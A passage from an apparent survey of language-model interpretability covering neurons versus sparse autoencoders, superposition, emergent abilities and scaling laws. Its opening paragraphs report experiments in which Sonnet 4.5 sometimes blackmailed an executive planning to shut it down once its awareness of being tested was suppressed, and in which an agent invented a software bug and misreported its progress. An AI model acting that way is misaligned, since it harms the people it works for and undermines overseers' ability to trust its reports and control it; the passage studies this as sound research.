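Gurnee and colleagues did this with a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and could blackmail him. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them its written reasoning mentioned that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. An internal representation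 of a single fact about the situation thus influenced what the model did much later, although in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

They also predicted that, if models reason with representations of things they could say, training a model to say something different when interrupted should change how it acts when uninterrupted. To test this, they trained Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when stopped mid-task and asked for one. They then gave it 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and had it report on its progress without asking it to reflect. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection from the trained model raised the score back to 0.22, but removing them from the original model made no difference.

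These experiments cover long texts, but each follows one idea or a small group of related ideas. None shows how a conclusion at one point in a chain of reasoning leads to another thousands of tokens later. The text the model writes provides part of the connection. With the J-space suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, probably because the written working stored results that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

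*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. It warns that the gap may widen as models grow and "reasoning emerges that we cannot yet trace". The longest internal chain in the experiments above had three steps, from 21 to 42 to 49, while models at the time of the survey were proving conjectures that had been open for more than a century.

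## Which units inside a network carry meaning

Researchers have explained language models using several kinds of units. Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in terms of neurons, Anthropic's attribution graphs use features from a second network, and the Jacobian lens uses one direction per word. The choice matters because a simple mechanism can look complicated in the wrong units. For example, researchers seemed to need a complicated probe to read the board inside Othello-GPT until they described the discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

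### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Neurons are the obvious candidates. Everything an MLP does beyond adding and scaling happens at its neurons, and researchers can find them without training another network.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they appear to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They scored that model's neurons for interpretability from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that, in the same year, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons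 interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The description "responds to cats or cars" may be accurate for a neuron, but it is hard to use in an explanation. A large positive weight from that neuron to a later one does not show whether the later neuron detects cats, cars or both.

### More features than dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose a network has to represent three features, and gives each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

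A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of that feature's direction and adding the products. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Many networks then apply a non-linear function that sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, so in this case two neurons represent three features without error.

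If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only for features that rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since the first goes up for A and down for both B and C.

A large model has far more room. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers in each token's residual stream. Two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by about 0.016, on a scale where identical directions overlap by 1. But small overlaps add up, so if 1,000 equally strong features were active at once in random directions, the reading for any one would typically be off by about half its correct value.

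Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but each feature can still be read exactly because the directions are at right angles. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others. In one, a network represents features non-linearly, and in the other, it represents things by combinations that do not break down into features. In the two-neuron example, researchers need only two directions, though neither is that of a single neuron. Under superposition, they have to find more directions than there are neurons.

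### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers first record a layer's activations on a large amount of text. For each recorded list of activations x, the autoencoder computes the strength fᵢ of every feature i in the dictionary, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

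fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is a list of weights that detects feature i, dᵢ is the direction that the feature contributes, and bᵢ and c are constants. Gradient descent adjusts all of these to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Each dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. After training, researchers try to name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. Later versions enforce sparsity in other ways, for example by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

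The penalty can produce features that the model does not use. Suppose an image model represents "red" and "round" by two directions at right angles. If the autoencoder represents a red ball with one unit of each, the penalty is 2λ. A single dictionary feature that points halfway between the two can rebuild the same activations with a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. If red balls are common enough in the data, the autoencoder can lower its training loss by learning a "red ball" feature, even though the model handles colour and shape separately.

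A related problem is that features split as the dictionary grows. Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of 512 neurons. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, which responded to the letters, to the digits, and to strings that encode ordinary text. The larger dictionary revealed something new, since nobody had expected the third distinction. But it is unclear whether the model has one base64 feature or three, because the count depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose. Someone who thinks that explanation comes in degrees can accept both dictionaries as descriptions at different levels of detail. Feature splitting is harder to reconcile with the claim that features are the basic units of a network.

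Autoencoders also lose information. Researchers measure this loss by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts as badly as the altered one. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original compute. The effect looks smaller as a percentage increase in error. By the formula in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", in which error falls with the 0.05 power of compute, a 12% increase in error is equivalent to a tenfold reduction in compute. Bushnaq used a different curve, but on it too a small increase in error corresponds to a large loss of compute. Studying a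 circuit means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which may increase the error further.

Leo Gao, who has worked on autoencoders at OpenAI, largely agreed with this way of measuring, but also wanted to judge autoencoders by how well people could explain each feature. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right curve is hard to find, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors. Later tools still have this problem. For example, Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs need error terms to match the original model.

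Those error terms are one form of the residue x − x̂, the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to rebuild. Nobody knows in general what the residue contains. It could be noise, rare features that the dictionary has no room for, or structure that does not suit a dictionary, such as a curve like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters.

### Cammarata's case against superposition in neurons

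In October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved to Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He had co-written "Zoom In", which introduced superposition through a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car detector fed into several neurons in the next layer that mostly responded to dogs. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it. Storing the feature this way is useful only if a later layer reads that combination of neurons, and Cammarata now reports that none does. He knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

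He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, so a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds. They did not mix more unrelated things, as they should have if networks do this when they run out of neurons. This is strong evidence that polysemantic neurons are not an inevitable result of limited space, at least in image networks, although judging whether a neuron is easy to interpret remains partly subjective.

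Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call it polysemantic. The cat and car neuron may have a similarly ordinary explanation. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

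A chain of reasonable steps can connect almost any two things, though. If a neuron counts as coherent whenever someone can reconstruct such a chain between the things it responds to, almost every neuron would qualify. Watching neurons during training makes the explanation more convincing, because researchers then observe the steps instead of imagining them. A stricter test would be to predict what a neuron will start responding to next.

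For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. The audits count "poles" instead of neurons. In most current models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second value u, and its activation is roughly

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) is close to zero when g is clearly negative and close to g when g is large. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers w and adds the result to the residual stream. When the gate is open, a positive u adds w and a negative u subtracts it, so the two signs can do different things. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles mainly do one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things, and that about 7% do two related things. Nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4%.

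He warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and how far one looks into weak activations. The strongest activations of a "Titanic" neuron concern the ship, but its weak ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also erred in the other direction, classifying some of this neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The models, the tools and the standard all differ from those behind the 1.7% of 2023, so the contrast with that figure does not measure progress on a single scale.

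### Unrelated inputs, one output

Most of this evidence concerns what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens to translate the addition into words. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron's addition translates to "John". An existing automated description of the neuron, written from the texts that activate it, does not mention the name.

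In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers an older worry that each layer might use its own code, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so the support for neurons does not come only from Goodfire.

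Neurons outside the 1% could also have more than one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and a different concept in another, for instance by changing sign. The lens also describes everything in single words, so it gives the same description to different concepts that share a word, such as "John" the apostle and "John" in the name of a program. Later parts of the model still have to use the context to tell them apart.

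Part of the disagreement about neurons comes from the word "monosemantic", which researchers use for a unit with a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five tests for such a unit: whether it is active on a coherent set of inputs, whether it reliably detects one concept, whether a short description fits it, whether it has one causal role, and whether splitting it further would not improve the explanation. The "John" neuron fails the test of coherent inputs but may pass the causal one. Only the last two tests are part of the paper's definition of the word. On that view, the 2023 ratings showed that neurons were hard for people to read, but not that they were the wrong units.

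Superposition may also occur in some parts of a model and be rare in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, and all 458,752 write to the same 4,096 numbers in a token's residual stream, so their output directions have to overlap. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also points to a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into working parts and finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

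A model can store more facts than it has neurons because a fact does not need its own neuron. Twenty neurons that can each be on or off have about a million combinations. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is consistent with the model storing facts as combinations of readable parts, although it means that no single neuron contains the fact.

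Neurons are not the best units in every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, the image network from 2012, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components captured more of what the network represents, and people found them easier to interpret. AlexNet predates the architectural changes that Cammarata credits with making neurons clearer, so both findings could be right. Neurons would then be good units because of how engineers now build networks, and a future architecture could change that.

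### Can a description predict a neuron?

People can find a theme in almost any set of examples, so a neuron with a plausible label may still be poorly understood. A better test of the label is whether someone can use it alone to predict when the neuron will be active.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran such tests at Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. To find out which activations matter, the researchers first kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts for every token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's error rose by 2.9%. By the same formula as before, that is like training with a little over half the compute, so the weak activations contribute something.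 The loss is still much smaller than the one Bushnaq reported for autoencoders, even though this test removed activations in every layer at once.

They then traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", each a distinct computational role. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each.

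Four kinds of test measured how good the descriptions were:

- Detection: a judge model, given only the description, decided whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- Mode classification: the test was whether an activation could be matched to the right mode.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, putting these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that such a repair could achieve.
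- Input synthesis: a model wrote new text to activate the neuron, and the text did so more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Input synthesis is especially good evidence, because a description that only summarised the known examples would be unlikely to produce one that activates the neuron more strongly. A 95% score on detection is less impressive than it seems. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages, whether or not the neuron is active in them. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would give about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. Random text is also easy to rule out, so a harder test would be telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah.

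Tigges and colleagues also used random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, as baselines. If people or agents could describe these mixtures as well as they describe neurons, good descriptions would reflect the describers more than the neurons. The case for treating neurons as natural units therefore depends on how much higher they score than random mixtures, as well as on the scores themselves.

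The results also depend on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would still hold for gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers often most need predictions for unfamiliar inputs like these. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons did change with the dataset.

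*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by what activates them and what they add, and uses them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Descriptions of neurons therefore carry information about what a model will do, but someone with enough labelled data can often answer a specific question more accurately without them.

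### From readable neurons to an explained capability

Goodfire's results are stronger evidence that people can describe neurons than that those descriptions explain what a model can do. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, which form about 100 billion pairs where a neuron in an earlier layer could affect one in a later layer. Labeling every neuron would not show which of these connections matter for a given task.

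According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, the critics in MIT Technology Review's article focus on this gap. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall outlook much. The November studies have since answered part of Potts's criticism by testing neurons with interventions and predictions. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since one can know what most neurons mainly do and still understand very little of how they work together. Cammarata himself says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that the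 importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during those talks. This is a reason to look for independent checks, which researchers have begun to provide.

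One such check, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. It found that the figure of 7.8% for Goodfire's model left out a "shared expert", a group of neurons that is active for every token and that Tigges and colleagues had not touched. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, though 12% would be enough if one ranked them all together. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. At ten words per neuron, a description of the neurons behind one token in that model would be nearly three million words long.

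inneratom-ai also questions how far the clarity of the neurons comes from the neurons themselves. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective mainly because the router sends each expert similar tokens. When the researchers grouped the same tokens by a standard sorting method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Whether this also applies to the model that Goodfire tested is not yet known, since its router depends much less on which token it receives.

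A single capability can require far fewer neurons. Months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and two colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, compared neurons with sparse autoencoders in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and found that both give equally sparse circuits. Their method uses rates of change to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an output, then tests the most important neurons by changing them. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons carried out steps such as getting from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. This is at least part of an explanation, because the researchers showed what each group contributes and in what order.

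Labeling individual neurons may not explain how a model does arithmetic. The same neuron can fit both the heuristics described by Nikankin and colleagues and the helix described by Kantamneni and Tegmark. Better labels will not decide between the two accounts, because the accounts differ over how the neurons work together.

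## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Arithmetic was one of the first abilities that seemed to appear without warning as language models grew. The version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6 billion weights solved 1% of three-digit additions, the one with 13 billion solved 8%, and the one with 175 billion 80%. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) contrasted jumps like this with the models' overall error, which fell smoothly and predictably.

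In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many more cases, which Berti and colleagues counted as 137. In one test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same basic design but 540 billion weights.

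Such surprises would show that capabilities are hard to explain only if the jump happens inside the model and not just in the test score, and if an ability that nobody predicted is also one that nobody can explain.

### How a test can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵, while the average number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p):

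| Chance that a digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A model whose accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 goes from failing almost every problem to solving most of them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the digits are not independent, since one wrong carry can make several of them wrong.

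The same reasoning makes the GPT-3 figures look less abrupt. If every answer had three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Accuracy on whole answers rose by about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models, and by 64 between the last two. Accuracy per digit rose by 64 points and then 44 per tenfold increase, so its improvement slowed while improvement on whole answers sped up.

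Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved gradually with model size. They also gave the models more problems and found that the small models, which had seemed to fail completely, sometimes succeeded. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on about 90% of tests with 100 problems.

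Multiple-choice tests can also create a jump, because a model that gives the correct one of two options a probability of 49% scores 0, while one that gives it 51% scores 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with model size and the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under either multiple-choice scoring or a metric that requires an exact match with the expected text. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models on some of the multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports, by choosing a strict enough metric.

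The jump in correct answers still matters in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is of little use. The jump was also hard to forecast, even with the smoother measures. Wei and colleagues had already found that the models' probability of giving the right answer improved before their test scores did, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise.

### Jumps that remain

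Berti and colleagues object that a smoother metric may measure the wrong thing. If a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also think the BIG-Bench analysis set its threshold for a jump too high. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an "emergence score" of 8.5, far below the required 100.

Some jumps also remain under a different metric. Wei and colleagues found them in translation from French to English and in modular arithmetic, even with partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. On several tests, performance stayed close to guessing until the pretraining loss (the error in predicting text) fell below a certain level, and then performance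 rose. That level was about the same for all three sizes. On two multiple-choice tests, the jump remained when Du and colleagues scored the models by the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues had also used the Brier score, so the choice of metric cannot be the only reason the two groups disagree.

A study by Gu and colleagues, described by Berti and colleagues, may explain one kind of jump. The researchers trained models on a large amount of web text mixed with invented biographies. A model learned almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, unless their share of the data exceeded a critical level. The researchers propose that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most, so it stores rare facts only once they become common enough or the model becomes large enough. The jump also appeared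 in the loss, so a strict test did not produce it.

Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly can also depend on chance. Zhao and colleagues trained between 200 and 250 small transformers of each size on counting and addition, with different random starting weights. Near the critical size, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between, but the proportion that succeeded rose smoothly with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size might therefore see a sharp jump or a gentle slope, depending on the runs. As with random patterns in the Game of Life, the proportion was more predictable than any single outcome.

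Berti and colleagues describe a third study, in which Sun and Wang looked at results for thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems, because the models differ in design and training data. If each family improves suddenly at a different size, the average over all of them will still look smooth.

### Induction heads

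One abrupt change has a known mechanism. Suppose a text has mentioned Marta Kowalska and now reaches the word "Marta" again. A good guess for the next word is "Kowalska", even if the name never appeared in the training data. Transformers make this guess with the help of induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers:

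1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The residual stream of "Kowalska" then records that "Marta" came before it.
2. At the second "Marta", the induction head attends to tokens that have "Marta" recorded as their predecessor, and so finds "Kowalska".
3. The induction head copies "Kowalska" to the current position and raises its logit.

The circuit works for any repeated sequence. To measure how much models use earlier text, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the difference suddenly grew. Induction heads formed at the same time, and a small bump appeared in the loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot build this circuit, showed no such change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single head could combine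 each token with the one before it, one-layer models showed the change too.

In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated most of the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability to use earlier text appeared together. A plausible reason the ability appears suddenly is that neither of the two heads involved helps much without the other. Once one has partly formed, improving the other starts to lower the loss, and both then develop quickly.

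This change happens while a single model trains, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found suggest the two are connected, since larger models generally reach a lower loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several measures, including word length and vocabulary use, jump together, and takes this as a sign that the model has really reorganised. But a jump in a continuous measure does not identify a mechanism, so researchers would still have to look inside the model, as Olsson and colleagues did, to find out what had changed.

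### Many small steps that form a smooth curve

If networks learn many skills suddenly, one might expect the overall loss to fall in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why it need not. Their model makes three assumptions:

- Predicting text depends on a very large number of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which a network either has or lacks.
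- Networks learn the most useful skills first.
- The frequency with which text calls for the kth skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is a positive constant.

After a network has learned the first n skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the rarer ones. If each missing skill costs the same amount whenever the text calls for it, that loss is proportional to

Σ 1/k^(1+α), summed over all k greater than n ≈ 1/(αn^α)

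If α = 1, for example, each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the avoidable loss about tenfold. With 10 skills, 5.8% of the original avoidable loss remains, with 100 about 0.6%, and with 1,000 about 0.06%. The drop from each additional skill soon becomes too small to see. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of weights, the loss follows a power law in model size. For real language models the exponent is below 0.1, which would mean a far longer list of rare skills.

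Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a network that had to learn many small puzzles, some common and some rare, such as whether an odd number of certain bits were 1. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, while its average loss fell along a power law. In language models, they found that loss dropped suddenly on some tokens as models grew and fell gradually on others. The tokens with gradual improvement may depend on several skills at once. This makes the theory hard to refute for language models, because any gradual improvement can be explained by assuming it involves enough separate skills.

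If the quanta model is right, an ability that depends on one rare skill should appear suddenly, and one that depends on hundreds of skills should appear gradually. Each skill could have its own compact mechanism, but a description of the whole network would have to list every mechanism.

### What a scaling law describes

A scaling law is a short formula that predicts a model's loss after training, such as the 2020 formula for language models, with its exponent of 0.05. According to Wei and colleagues, such curves had held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scaling laws are a shortcut because developers can use them to estimate the loss of an expensive model before training it, even though they cannot work out its weights in advance.

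The formula does not identify a mechanism, though. The quanta model is one possible source of a power law, and Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that derives scaling from superposition instead. The two theories describe the inside of the network very differently, and a good fit to the loss curve does not decide between them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, draws a similar contrast when he attributes the intelligence of current systems mostly to training a network to predict text, which he calls "a much simpler and less interpretable process" than the techniques built on top of it.

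In the same post, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured as log-perplexity, on a set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, reversing the sign, and averaging the results. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

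Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one year at the second.

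If computation had grown by the same factor every year, a power law would predict that loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the absolute reductions would shrink. But the horizontal axis of METR's graph shows release dates, while a scaling law relates loss to computation. By the 2020 exponent, reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much computation. That exponent came from different text and may not apply to OpenAI's code, but such an increase since GPT-4's release in 2023 would not be extraordinary. A scaling law can therefore hold while progress speeds up over time, if developers increase computation unevenly.

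gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes just such an account. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and available computing power within a few months. gw does not claim that this is certainly true but calls it the hypothesis to beat. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would be a much better test of the law.

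Part of the change in slope could also come from the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the graph is an artefact, but doubts it.

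A scaling law holds only for a particular way of training, even when it predicts only loss from computation. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations of training, the improvement in data over that period was equivalent to using up to 12 times more computation, and the improvement in recipes was equivalent to using up to 3.7 times more. The paper measured these improvements on benchmarks because losses on different datasets are not comparable. A formula fitted in 2019 could therefore have been wrong for the models of 2025 even if its mathematical form still applied.

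### Predicting abilities before they appear

Forecasters would usually rather know what a model will be able to do than how well it will predict text. One approach is to measure successes that are too rare to show up in an ordinary test. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass-at-k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts to predict how well the model trained with the most computation in a series will perform, based on models trained with less. The tasks include mathematics and coding. The paper compares three kinds of formula, one based on training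 computation, one on the number of weights and training tokens, and one on the probability that the models trained with less computation assign to correct reference solutions.

These methods solve part of the puzzle Wei and colleagues left, because an ability no longer counts as absent from small models if its p can be measured in them. The methods work less well for an ability such as proving a major conjecture, where small models may fail no matter how many attempts they make. Researchers can then look for easier tasks that improve in step with the one they care about. Berti and colleagues list such proxy tasks among current forecasting methods, along with FLP, which predicts a model's loss from its training computation and then its performance from the loss.

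The second step of FLP is the weak one. Berti and colleagues cite two models that had the same perplexity but performed very differently on data unlike their training text. Later training can separate models even further. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, recommends using loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out the effect of later training.

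New training methods can also break trends in the abilities themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Forecasts that extended the older trend would have been too low. OpenAI now expects further transformative capabilities at log-perplexities between 0.68 and 0.70, but a range of losses does not show which ones. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on OpenAI's graph.

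### Hard to forecast, hard to explain

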